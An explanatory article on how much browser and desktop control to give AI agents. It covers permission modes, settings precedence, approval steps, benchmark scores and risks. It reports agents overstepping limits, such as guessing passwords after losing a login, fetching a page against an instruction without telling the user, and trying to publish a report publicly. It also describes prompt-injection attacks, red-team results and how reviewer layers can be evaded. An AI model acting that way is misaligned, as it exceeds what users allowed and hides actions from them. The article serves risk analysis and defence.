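# How much browser and desktop control to give AI agents, and who should decide

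## What does it mean to give an AI agent control of a browser or desktop?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Many agents can now use the same graphical interfaces as people. *Browser control* is an agent's ability to open pages, read them, click, type and submit forms in a web browser. *Desktop control*, which vendors call "computer use", is its ability to see the screen and operate native applications by mouse and keyboard. Both let an agent use the many applications that offer no interface for other programs. They also create risk, because the agent can reach mail, money, private files and system settings in the same way.

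Programs have operated other programs for decades. In 1990, Allen Cypher's Eager inferred repetitive procedures from a person's actions and previewed its prediction of the next step. Sikuli, which MIT researchers presented in 2009, followed a scripted order of steps and located buttons by searching the screen for a picture of them. AI Engineer's *Computer Use*, a technical guide for developers that traces this history, distinguishes scripted tools from agents that select each operation based on the task and what the interface currently shows. Because such an agent selects its clicks as it runs, nobody can review them in advance. Control has to come from limits on what the agent can reach and from checks while it runs.

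Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic that runs in a terminal, and Codex, from OpenAI, both have such limits and checks. Both companies publish detailed manuals, which are good evidence of what a setting does. Because the companies also sell the agents, the manuals are poor evidence of how much a setting protects anyone.

### Observation and action

Desktop control is a loop. Software captures the screen, and the model reads it and proposes an input, such as a click at some point or a line of text. The software delivers that input and captures the screen again. As AI Engineer points out, application software takes the screenshots and applies the commands, and the model's output is only a request.

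Permissions depend on a program that sits between the model's request and the click, and can refuse the click or hold it until a person agrees. Anthropic says that Claude Code itself enforces the permission rules, while written instructions to the model only influence what it attempts.

An agent can observe an interface in several ways, each of which leaves something out. A screenshot records only the visible region. In a browser, the software can also read the Document Object Model, the page's internal structure of elements. A third source is the accessibility tree, a description of the interface written for screen readers and similar aids, which gives each control a role (such as "button"), a name and a state. AI Engineer reports a demonstration with a deceptive advertisement in which the page structure supplied to the agent lacked the "sponsored" label because the label was part of an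 image. A screenshot showed the label but could miss context further down the page. Desktop agents also combine these sources. In an independent review, MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* describes Codex loading the full contents and hierarchy of a window through the accessibility tree, which can give it more information than a screenshot.

The screen can change after an agent reads it and before the agent acts. Suppose the software sends the model a half-size crop of a page, starting at the point (100, 80), and the model picks the point (120, 60) in that picture. The software converts this to a location on the page by dividing by the scale, 0.5, and adding the starting point, which gives (340, 200). If an advertisement then loads and pushes the button down 80 pixels, the click misses the button even though the arithmetic is right. Keystrokes can go wrong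 in a similar way. In another of AI Engineer's examples, the agent prepares to press Space on a button marked "Open report", but a dialog opens first and moves the keyboard focus to "Cancel", so Space now cancels. Even if a person had approved the agent's intention to open the report, the keystroke would have had a different effect.

The loop is also slow. In a June 2025 study that AI Engineer summarises, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang measured one agent on 37 desktop tasks and found that planning and reflection took roughly 75 to 94 per cent of the elapsed time. That agent used GPT-4.1, an old model by now, so the percentages may not apply to current systems, though these still have to alternate between checking the screen and planning.

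### Four routes to the same service

An agent seldom needs the screen for everything. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* (the CLI is the command-line version of Claude Code) lists four routes to an application or service, in the order in which Claude Code tries them:

1. A dedicated connector, usually an MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for a service to offer an agent a set of defined operations.
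2. A shell command, meaning a typed instruction to the operating system.
3. Browser control, through an extension for Chrome.
4. Desktop control, for whatever the other routes cannot reach: native applications, phone simulators, design tools with no programming interface.

Anthropic gives precision and speed as its reasons for the order, since desktop control is the "broadest and slowest" of the four. A connector call specifies the operation and the record it concerns. An agent using the screen has to find that record first. If a table has two rows, "Project Cedar" and "Project Maple", each with its own Edit button, the agent has to recognise the word "Edit" and also work out which button belongs to the right project. The connector also finishes in one call what may take an agent a dozen rounds of looking and clicking on the screen.

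The ranking also has a safety reason, which is *exposure*, meaning everything an agent can see or change with the access it has. A calendar connector exposes a calendar, while desktop control runs on the user's actual desktop and exposes whatever the approved applications display. The ranking is only approximate, though. Shell commands rank above the browser because they are precise, but they can still reach very far. Anthropic warns that blocking one web tool achieves little if the agent can fetch any address from the shell. How much shell commands expose depends on whether they run in a sandbox, an enforced limit on files and network access.

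jxnl.co's *Three Ways Codex Can Use a Computer* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, recommends much the same order: use "the narrowest tool that can finish the job". In one of its examples, a connector for the chat service Slack could not upload files, so the agent used desktop control to click "Add file" and post a video. The workaround was welcome because the connector simply lacked the feature. If someone had left uploads out on purpose, the same clicks would have bypassed that restriction. A narrow connector therefore restrains an agent only if the agent has no broader route to the same service.

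### The settings behind a permission

Settings determine which routes are open and when the agent has to wait for a yes. Where a setting sits determines whom it affects, as Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* explains for Claude Code:

| Kind of setting | Where it sits | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| User settings | A file in a person's home directory | That person, in every project on the machine |
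| Repository settings | A file in the project folder, which the team commits along with the code | Everyone who copies the project |
| Managed settings | A system file, a device policy or an administrator's console | Everyone to whom the employer deploys them |

A fourth file holds one person's preferences for one project and is normally kept out of the shared code. When the files conflict, managed settings take priority, except for a few security settings where a stricter value in a lower-priority file still applies.

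One of the most important settings is the *permission mode*, which determines which actions the agent can take without approval, which need approval and which the program refuses. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes. In Manual mode, the agent needs approval for everything except reading. In auto mode, a second model reviews proposed actions instead of a person. Bypass mode runs nearly everything without approval, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers or virtual machines. A rule that explicitly denies an action still blocks it, even in bypass mode.

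*Workspace trust* guards against a stranger's project that comes with settings granting the agent permissions. The user must confirm once that the folder is trustworthy. Until then, Claude Code ignores shared rules that would allow it to do more, but immediately applies those that only restrict it. For a code repository, the confirmation covers the whole repository and carries over to later sessions.

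Trusting a folder doesn't make the web pages and documents that the agent reads later safe. *Prompt injection* is text in a page, file or screen that an agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. The loop makes it possible because every observation goes back into the model as input, and the model can't reliably tell the user's request from a sentence in an email that imitates one. Settings files and trust dialogs can limit what an agent can do once fooled, but they don't remove that weakness.

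A *feature switch* makes browser or desktop control available, while a *stop control* halts an agent that is already acting. In Claude Code, the Esc key is a stop control. It ends the current action and returns the screen to the user, but desktop control stays enabled for the next request.

### Turning on desktop control in Claude Code

A developer who has written a small Mac application might want Claude Code to open it, move a slider in the preferences window and check that the label changes. Five decisions come between installing Claude Code and the agent's first click.

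| Decision | Who makes it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| To ship the feature switched off, and to certain customers only | Anthropic | Until Anthropic changes the product |
| To enable it for a project | The user | Until the user disables it in that project |
| To grant Accessibility and Screen Recording | The user, at a macOS prompt | Normally until the user revokes it |
| To allow an application | The user, at a prompt in the terminal | The current session |
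| To click or type | The model, within the allowed applications | One action |

Anthropic itself limits who can use desktop control from the command line, and how. The feature is a research preview for macOS, available on the Pro and Max plans but not on Team or Enterprise. It requires an interactive session, so an unattended script cannot use it.

The developer then opens the menu of MCP servers in Claude Code and enables the one named "computer-use". It appears there because Anthropic has packaged the broadest route as a connector. The choice applies only to this project. Claude Code stores MCP configurations and per-project state in a file in the user's home directory, so the choice most likely stays on this machine and isn't copied with the code.

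When the agent first tries to use the computer, the developer sees a request for two macOS permissions. Accessibility, named for the screen readers and other aids Apple built it for, lets the agent click, type and scroll. Screen Recording lets it see the screen. These permissions are much coarser than the project switch. macOS lists the terminal application as the permitted program and doesn't distinguish between Claude Code projects, so a developer who enables the feature in a second project may find the permissions already in place. They can also lapse unexpectedly. *macOS permissions*, part of the documentation for another agent, OpenClaw, explains that macOS ties a permission to a program's signature, identifier and location on disk, and may drop it if any of these change.

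Claude Code applies a narrower permission within that broad grant. When the agent first needs the developer's application, a prompt in the terminal shows the application's name, extras such as clipboard access, and the number of other applications that will be hidden while the agent works. The developer can allow access for the session or deny it. Some applications carry a warning, because approving a terminal is equivalent to giving shell access, and Finder, the Mac's file manager, can read or write any file. Even after approval, Anthropic restricts the agent to viewing in browsers and clicking in terminals.

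Claude Code then hides the other applications, leaves the terminal visible to the developer but keeps it out of the screenshots, and takes a lock so that no other session can use the screen. The model opens the preferences window, drags the slider and reads the label. Anthropic states that Claude checks each action and flags possible prompt injection on the screen. However, the developer approved only the use of the application for the session, and the model chooses every click inside it.

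OpenAI's *Computer Use* describes nearly the same sequence for the Codex app. The user installs a plugin, grants the same two macOS permissions and then approves applications one by one. The German technology outlet heise, in *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state*, observed that those two permissions in principle let the app do anything on the computer, and that Codex itself sets the limits for each application. The products differ mainly in how long an approval lasts. Codex offers "Always allow", which applies to future tasks until the user removes the application from a list, whereas an approval in the Claude Code terminal expires with the session. Codex is also stricter about terminals. It cannot operate them or its own window, because OpenAI judged that doing so could get around its security policies. It also cannot approve macOS security and privacy prompts, so it cannot grant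 itself the system permissions.

This sequence involves four questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what the agent can reach, which depends on the route, the approved applications and what those applications contain. A developer who approves Finder for a harmless task has exposed the whole disk. The second is who approves the access, which may be a person answering a prompt, an automated reviewer, an employer through a rule, or nobody. The third is who can stop the agent after approval, which requires someone who is watching or can be reached in time. The fourth is what happens if nobody chooses. In Claude Code, desktop control stays off until the user enables it. But on Pro and Max, the plans that offer desktop control, Anthropic has made auto the usual starting permission mode, so a user who enables desktop control and changes nothing else will normally work in sessions where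 a model reviews actions in the user's place.

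## What does wider access gain, and what does it put at risk?

The main gain from desktop control is access to software that the other routes cannot reach. Anthropic's examples include design tools, hardware control panels and proprietary applications. Without desktop control, the agent has to stop at such a program and a person has to do the step by hand.

An agent can also test an application the way a user would. In one of Anthropic's examples, a settings window cuts off its contents when it is small. The agent shrinks the window until the fault appears, takes a screenshot, corrects the style sheet and checks the window again. A check of the code alone could easily miss this fault, because the program runs without error.

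Many office tasks also require several programs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, includes a task in which the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the rules in a PDF, fill in an old web portal, collect receipts from an email account and charges from a bank's site, and find the employee's details in an earlier claim. Partway through, a new email changes what the agent should submit. An agent limited to connectors would need one for every service involved, including the old portal. Of the benchmark's 108 tasks, 64.8 per cent require at least two applications or services.

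### How often agents finish the work

The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Software checks the final state of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints, such as the right amount in the right field. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that this produces two scores. *Full completion* is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. *Partial credit* is the average fraction of checkpoints that pass. An agent that met 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on an expense claim would earn 96 per cent for partial credit and zero for full completion, and the accounts department might still send the claim back.

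In June 2026, the best result was from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which fully completed 20.6 per cent of tasks. OpenAI later reported 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but the two scores aren't comparable. According to Steel.dev, whose leaderboard records who ran each test and how, OpenAI's figure is a partial-credit score. It also covers only an "offline subset" of a revised set of tasks that XLANG Lab released in August. The June figure for partial credit was 54.8 per cent, which is a fairer comparison but still comes from a different version of the test.

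Newer results show progress. Claude Opus 5 has the highest full-completion score on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, at 44.33 per cent. Snorkel AI is a partner in the benchmark, so it isn't a wholly independent source.

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | XLANG Lab's own run |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab's own run |
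| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI's run |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline subset |

Small differences in this table mean little. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 a second time at the same effort setting, with 31.4 per cent full completion, and doesn't explain why the two scores differ. The software company Vellum, citing Anthropic's table, gives the same model 39.6 per cent. A cautious estimate is that the best agents now finish between a third and a little under half of these tasks.

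Agents do far better on short tasks. The original OSWorld tasks take a person about two minutes. In Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the benchmark team's verified results, Claude Fable 5 completes 86.0 per cent of them and the best system 90.2 per cent. XLANG Lab found the same pattern within OSWorld 2.0, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24 per cent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

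Agents also struggle with some shorter tasks. Among the tasks that a skilled person finishes within half an hour, XLANG Lab classed only 11.1 per cent as easy for the agents it tested and 44.4 per cent as hard. In one of its booking tasks, a person can easily close a drifting advertisement, but the advertisement moves before the agent's click arrives.

### Cost, speed and the comparison with connectors

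Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in XLANG Lab's best run and finished only about one task in five, so each finished task cost roughly $350. GPT-5.5 finished a smaller share of its tasks, but at about $25.50 per task, each finished task cost just under $200. Neither figure includes the cost of finding out which tasks had failed.

Browser tasks can be much cheaper. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80 of 100 tasks on live websites for $580.87, or $7.26 per completed task. Browser Use ran the test with its own browser-control library.

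Agents are also getting faster. According to OpenAI figures recorded by Steel.dev, GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 75, both with simulated delays. Both would be faster than a typical person, although OpenAI tested them on the offline subset and the human median covers all 108 tasks.

OSWorld 2.0 provides only indirect evidence on whether connectors would do better than clicking. XLANG Lab classified 78 per cent of GPT-5.5's effort as work with code, programming interfaces and files. For Claude Opus 4.7 that share was 37 per cent, with another 37 per cent going to work on the screen. When both models could send several actions at once, GPT-5.5 needed about 150 tool calls per task and Opus 4.7 about 597. GPT-5.5 also scored zero on fewer tasks (19 per cent against 31 per cent), but Opus 4.7 finished more tasks (18.2 per cent against 13.0 per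 cent).

The two models also failed differently. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 stayed closer to the visible application and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed a colleague's approval. XLANG Lab warns that these results come from one run per model and that the models differ in ability, so the way each model worked on the spreadsheet may not have caused the difference. Editing a raw file is also riskier than calling a connector, which offers only defined operations. The evidence therefore supports the claim that avoiding the screen saves steps, but it doesn't establish that it prevents errors.

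### Four different risks

Wider access creates four risks, which have different causes and need different remedies.

An agent can cause harm by mistake while trying to do exactly what the user asked. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of disk space left, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. Another agent, told to upload a project to a code-hosting service, also uploaded a secret access key that someone had left in one of the files. Agents seldom repair such errors. XLANG Lab found that every model spent less than 7 per cent of its effort on recovering from mistakes or fixing them.

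How much harm a mistake does depends on where it happens. A full disk is a nuisance on a disposable virtual machine, but it can crash other programs and lose unsaved files on the computer that someone works on.

**Actions beyond the request.** An agent can correctly carry out an action that the user never agreed to. Anthropic describes several cases in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report it published with the model. An early version accidentally lost its login to a service, tried common passwords and then found another way in. A near-final version used a shell command to fetch a web page despite an instruction not to, and didn't tell the user. Anthropic saw attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of the model outputs it monitored.

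XLANG Lab reports much higher numbers for a broader category. In 216 runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33 per cent of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14 per cent. Much of this may be harmless, since a user may prefer an agent that reads a page's data directly to one that scrolls through it. Bypassing the interface becomes a problem when the interface carries a warning or a restriction. One agent, for example, repeatedly force-quit an office program and ignored its messages about recovering documents.

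Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives another example, from the company's own staff. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated reviewer stopped it. Anthropic also used a model to re-grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Anthropic found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Anthropic looked only at flagged sessions. The gap may partly reflect differences in who used each mode or for what tasks.

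Screen access can expose private data even when the agent makes no error and nobody attacks it. Claude Code sends each screenshot to Anthropic's model, so whatever an approved application displays leaves the user's machine. Someone who approves a mail program so that the agent can find one invoice also shows it the senders and subject lines of every other message in view. Hiding other applications doesn't hide the irrelevant parts of an approved window.

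Limits on clicking don't stop an agent from disclosing private information it sees on the screen. Claude Code's desktop control, for example, makes browsers and trading platforms view-only. The agent can't place an order on a trading platform, but its screenshots still show the account balance, and it might copy that balance into a summary that the user sends to someone else.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider chooses what the agent tries to do. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in June that the security company LayerX had got several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to bypass their safeguards. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described successful attacks by four research teams within ten days. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.

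The programmer Simon Willison, who writes independently about AI security, separates accidental damage from prompt injection and worries more about injection. This makes sense because an attacker can aim for the most valuable thing within reach, whereas the harm from an accident depends on the error. Anthropic adds that a single malicious text on a public page can affect every agent that reads it, without the attacker choosing victims.

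A defence against one risk may not protect against another. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* treats an agent's "unsafe shortcut" as a different problem from injection and describes separate checks for it. A filter that searches web pages for hidden instructions wouldn't have prevented the full disk, because no hidden instruction caused it.

### Why a logged-in browser raises the stakes

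When a person logs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a token and treats later requests that carry the token as coming from that person. An agent in the same browser can therefore act as the user, without a password, on every site where the user is logged in.

Working in a logged-in browser makes each of the four risks worse. A mistaken click on "Buy" can place an order, whereas an agent without a login would reach a login page and stop. An agent that meets an obstacle on one site can look for a way around it through the user's other accounts. Private data is at risk even if it isn't on the screen when the task starts, because the agent can open the user's mail or bank page in one step.

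Wider access increases the risk from prompt injection the most. According to Anthropic, injection is especially dangerous when a model can both access private data and act on the user's behalf, because an attacker can then have the data sent out. An agent using a logged-in browser can do both. The hostile text can also be on a different site from the one where the damage happens. A comment on a public forum could direct the agent to the user's mailbox, even if neither the forum nor the mail service has a security flaw.

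Giving the agent a separate browser with no logins reduces the risk, but also prevents it from doing anything that requires an account. Google takes an intermediate approach with Gemini, which by default browses on isolated machines in the cloud and hands the browser to the user for some sensitive steps. Isolation protects the files on the user's own computer, but not an account that the user logs in to on the isolated machine.

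### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Trajectory Labs ran the most detailed recent comparison of injection attacks across products, testing the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results in its announcement that auto mode was becoming the default.

Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. In each, the agent read material containing hostile instructions while working on a task. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that could irreversibly harm a real user, such as sending out private data, committing financial fraud or phishing for credentials. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times for every combination of model and permission mode, or 720 attempts per combination. Codex's counterparts to auto mode and bypass mode are Auto-review and Full Access.

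| Product and model | Permission mode | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each model |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages correspond to 42 successful attacks with the reviewer and 137 without it, so the reviewer stopped a little over two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The Claude figures are much weaker evidence about the reviewer, because the models resisted nearly every attack even in bypass mode, which left almost nothing for auto mode to stop.

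Some tasks gave the agent text from its tools, and others required it to operate a browser through screenshots. Anthropic states that attack success rates differed between the two, and that attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded more often on the browser tasks. Auto mode remained effective against the attacks in both settings.

These results have several limitations. Trajectory Labs connected both products to Chrome with the same simple software of its own, which made the comparison more even but left the vendors' own browser extensions and their built-in safeguards untested. Anthropic describes the results as a measurement of the underlying model. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort. Shortly before Anthropic published, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the results.

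A more important limitation is that Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. No attacker studied auto mode, saw what it blocked and tried again. The evaluation shows how well the products resist ready-made attacks, which is useful because many real attackers will reuse what worked elsewhere. It can't show how well the products would resist attacks designed specifically for them.

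The sample is also too small to rule out a low failure rate. If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But ten runs of one scenario are nearly repeats of the same test. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the upper limit to about 4 per cent.

### What other tests found

On 26 August 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic published the zero, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a working attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that a variant succeeded in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Rehberger cautioned that these samples are too small to give a general success rate. Three successes in five runs are compatible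 with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, but even 15 per cent is far from zero. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes the attack as a series of small decisions by the agent, each defensible, that together amounted to something nobody had approved.

The two results are compatible. Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed collection of attacks works, while Rehberger showed that a skilled person could find an attack that works. The Trajectory Labs result is more relevant to a user who wants to know whether everyday browsing is fairly safe, and Rehberger's is more relevant to an employer whose staff handle information worth a targeted attack.

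Earlier evidence points the same way. In October 2025, Rehberger showed that Claude could be made to send out private data, according to The Next Web. Nasr and colleagues reported in *The attacker moves second* (2025) that stronger, adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection, and Anthropic cites the paper when discussing the weakness of tests that use fixed attacks. In December 2025, The Decoder reports, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

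Dziemian (2026) describes a much larger test, a public competition by the security company Gray Swan in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against each model. Contestants had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, so a person reading the agent's final answer might have missed a successful attack. Gray Swan designed the competition with British and American government institutes, but also with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it was only partly independent of the vendors.

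Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that the risk of a successful attack depends on the type of access the model has. According to February 2026 figures reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempted attacks succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time.

Newer models have narrowed this gap. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that, without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.56 per cent of attempts in coding, 0.54 per cent in desktop control and 3.70 per cent in browser control. With auto mode, none of the browser attacks worked. The three rates come from different attackers and scenarios, so they aren't a reliable measure of how much the risk differs between browser and desktop control. Newer models also aren't always safer. Without safeguards, the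 same browser attacks succeeded in 29.7 per cent of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5.

### How small probabilities add up

Someone who uses an agent every day meets many pages, so the chance that one attack works is only the starting point. Let *p* be the probability that a single exposure to an attack succeeds. The probability that it fails is 1 − *p*. If *n* exposures are independent, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the probability that at least one succeeds is:

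1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table applies this to four rates. Three are from Trajectory Labs, and the fourth, 0.2 per cent, is the rate for a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 in a benchmark that Gray Swan built after its competition.

| Success rate per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59.4% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 18.1% | 86.5% |
| 5.83% | 45.2% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
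| 19.03% | 87.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An exposure here means an encounter with an actual attack, and most web pages contain none. If, for example, one page in 10,000 carries an attack that works 5.83 per cent of the time, the risk per page is 0.000583 per cent, and someone whose agent reads 1,000 pages faces a risk of about 0.6 per cent. The share of pages that carry attacks therefore matters as much as the success rate, but none of these tests measures it, because the agent is certain to meet an attack in each one.

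The formula also assumes that an attack is equally likely to succeed at every exposure and that one result doesn't affect another. Researchers can check these assumptions by testing repeated attempts. For the Gray Swan benchmark, for example, Anthropic reports the attacker's chance of success after one attempt and after 15.

| Model | Measured, 1 attempt | Formula, 15 attempts | Measured, 15 attempts |
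|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

The formula overestimates the chance of success each time. For Claude Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, it predicts an 86 per cent chance after ten attempts. VentureBeat reports a measured rate of 78.6 per cent after 200 attempts.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are riskier than others. Anthropic's desktop test of Opus 5 made 200 attack attempts in each of 14 scenarios. The 0.54 per cent success rate amounts to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in a single scenario, where about 7.5 per cent of attempts worked. If the risk had been the same in every scenario, the formula would predict at least one success in about nine of the 14.

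An average can therefore overstate or understate a user's risk. The risk is below 0.54 per cent for someone whose work resembles the 13 resistant scenarios, but much higher for someone who repeatedly does the vulnerable task. Ten exposures at 7.5 per cent give a 54 per cent chance of at least one successful attack, compared with 5 per cent at the average rate.

Attempts also aren't independent when attackers learn from them. If attackers can see why one attempt failed and adjust the next, *p* rises with each try and the formula's result is too low. Detection can make the result too high, because a website or vendor that notices the early attempts may block later ones.

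For an employer, the risks to different employees are also linked, because their agents may run the same model and read the same page. Suppose that 1,000 employees each have agents that read 1,000 pages, at the risk per page above. The expected number of successful attacks is about six, whether or not the risks are independent. If they are independent, the attacks will probably be scattered over time and across staff. If they are linked, most months may pass without an attack succeeding, and then one hostile page may compromise dozens of agents on the same day.

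The same question arises when a vendor stacks safeguards. In Anthropic's auto mode, one layer inspects what the agent reads and another judges what it is about to do. Anthropic says the two fail independently. If each missed 10 per cent of attacks and their misses were unrelated, only 1 per cent would get past both. But both layers could miss an attack for the same reason, for example because every step looks ordinary. If most misses overlapped in this way, the combined miss rate might be close to 10 per cent.

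## How finely can access be divided?

Unlike the two layers of auto mode, limits on access can stop an attack without detecting it. An agent that can't open a mailbox can't leak its contents, however cleverly someone has written the hostile text. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a guide to the company's agent for office work, gives two conditions for a successful injection attack: the agent reads material from outside the sources the user trusts, and it can take actions that would harm the user. A limit that removes either condition makes an attack harder.

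Users can set such limits for each application, for each website or browser session, or for a whole machine.

### Levels for each application

Claude's desktop control gives the agent more or less freedom depending on the type of application. Anthropic's *Desktop application* lists the levels, which users can't change:

| Level | What the agent can do | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| View only | Look at the application but not operate it | Trading platforms and browsers |
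| Click only | Use the mouse to click and scroll, without any keyboard input | Code editors and terminals |
| Full control | Use both mouse and keyboard freely | All other applications |

Anthropic uses the two lower levels to steer the agent towards a more precise tool. For a web page, that tool is the Chrome extension or the browser built into the Claude application. Both can apply checks for each site, and in the built-in browser an automated reviewer examines clicks and typing on outside pages even in bypass mode. Approval for desktop control covers Chrome as a whole, whatever site is open. For a terminal, the more precise tool is Claude Code's shell tool, which compares each command with the permission rules before running it. If the agent could type into a terminal window, it could get around those rules.

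This reason doesn't explain the limit on trading platforms, for which Claude has no dedicated tool. That limit more likely exists because trades move money and are hard to reverse. Anthropic's documentation is also inconsistent about the limit. *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that desktop control blocks investment and cryptocurrency applications by default, which is stricter than view-only. Users of the desktop application can avoid relying on either description by adding a trading program to a list of denied applications. The command-line version has no such list yet.

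Anthropic adds a warning to the approval prompts for terminals, code editors, Finder and System Settings. For terminals and code editors, the warning is that approval is equivalent to shell access. The agent can only click in these applications, but a click can be enough to run code. Many code editors have a Run button, and the agent may have written the file that the button runs.

Finder and System Settings have no lower level, so approving either one gives the agent full control of it. The agent needs approval for Finder even to click the desktop or the Dock, so people may grant it for a trivial reason. Approval for System Settings expires with the session, but the changes the agent makes there remain.

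Limits on applications also leave a gap when one application opens another. If the agent clicks a link in an approved mail program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from the agent but can't stop the link from opening. Opening the link can itself do harm, because a web address can contain data, such as an account number, which the browser sends to the site when it loads the page.

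The levels also don't separate one action from another inside an application. *Full control* of a mail program covers reading, writing, sending and deleting. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, an essay from December 2025, gives the example of a user who wants an agent to draft an email but never to send one. The Send button is on the same screen as the draft. The essay recommends giving agents a separate interface that offers only the permitted operations, so that an agent without a "send" operation can't send. This would be a much firmer limit than an instruction, but the maker of each application would have to build the interface, and desktop control is mostly for applications whose makers haven't.

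### Tabs, sites and logins

Browsers can divide access more finely, because they track which site each page comes from and which login belongs to it. Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, has a built-in browser where agents can test web applications. Microsoft's *Use browser tools with agents* explains that an agent's access to a page depends on who opened it.

When the agent opens a page, VS Code starts a temporary session without the cookies or stored data from the user's other tabs, so websites treat the agent as a visitor who hasn't logged in. The agent can't read a page the user opened until the user selects "Share with Agent" and confirms. It can then use that tab, with its cookies, stored data and login, until the user selects the button again. An agent can ask for access to a tab, but VS Code automatically refuses in autopilot, where the agent keeps working without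 waiting for the user.

GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary whose Copilot agent uses these tools, adds that agents working in parallel can't see each other's tabs. A site can use the camera, microphone, location, notifications or clipboard contents only if the user approves it for that site, and the agent can't give this approval. The clipboard rule is useful because people often copy passwords and other private text.

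A single tab can still expose a lot. Someone who shares a webmail tab so that the agent can find one receipt has shared the whole mailbox. Unsharing the tab stops further access, but the model has already received whatever the agent read.

Anthropic offers a similar choice between two browsers. The one built into the Claude application has a clean profile without the user's saved logins, although the user can log in to sites there. The Chrome extension works in the user's own browser, with their saved logins. In the built-in browser, the agent needs approval the first time it acts on each outside site, and a subdomain counts as a separate site.

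The extension also distinguishes between actions on the same site. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, even if a user chooses "Always allow actions on this site", the agent still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Anthropic prohibits purchases and account creation altogether. These limits work only if the system recognises what a click will do. Anthropic says that similar prohibitions in desktop control come from training and instructions and "aren't absolute".

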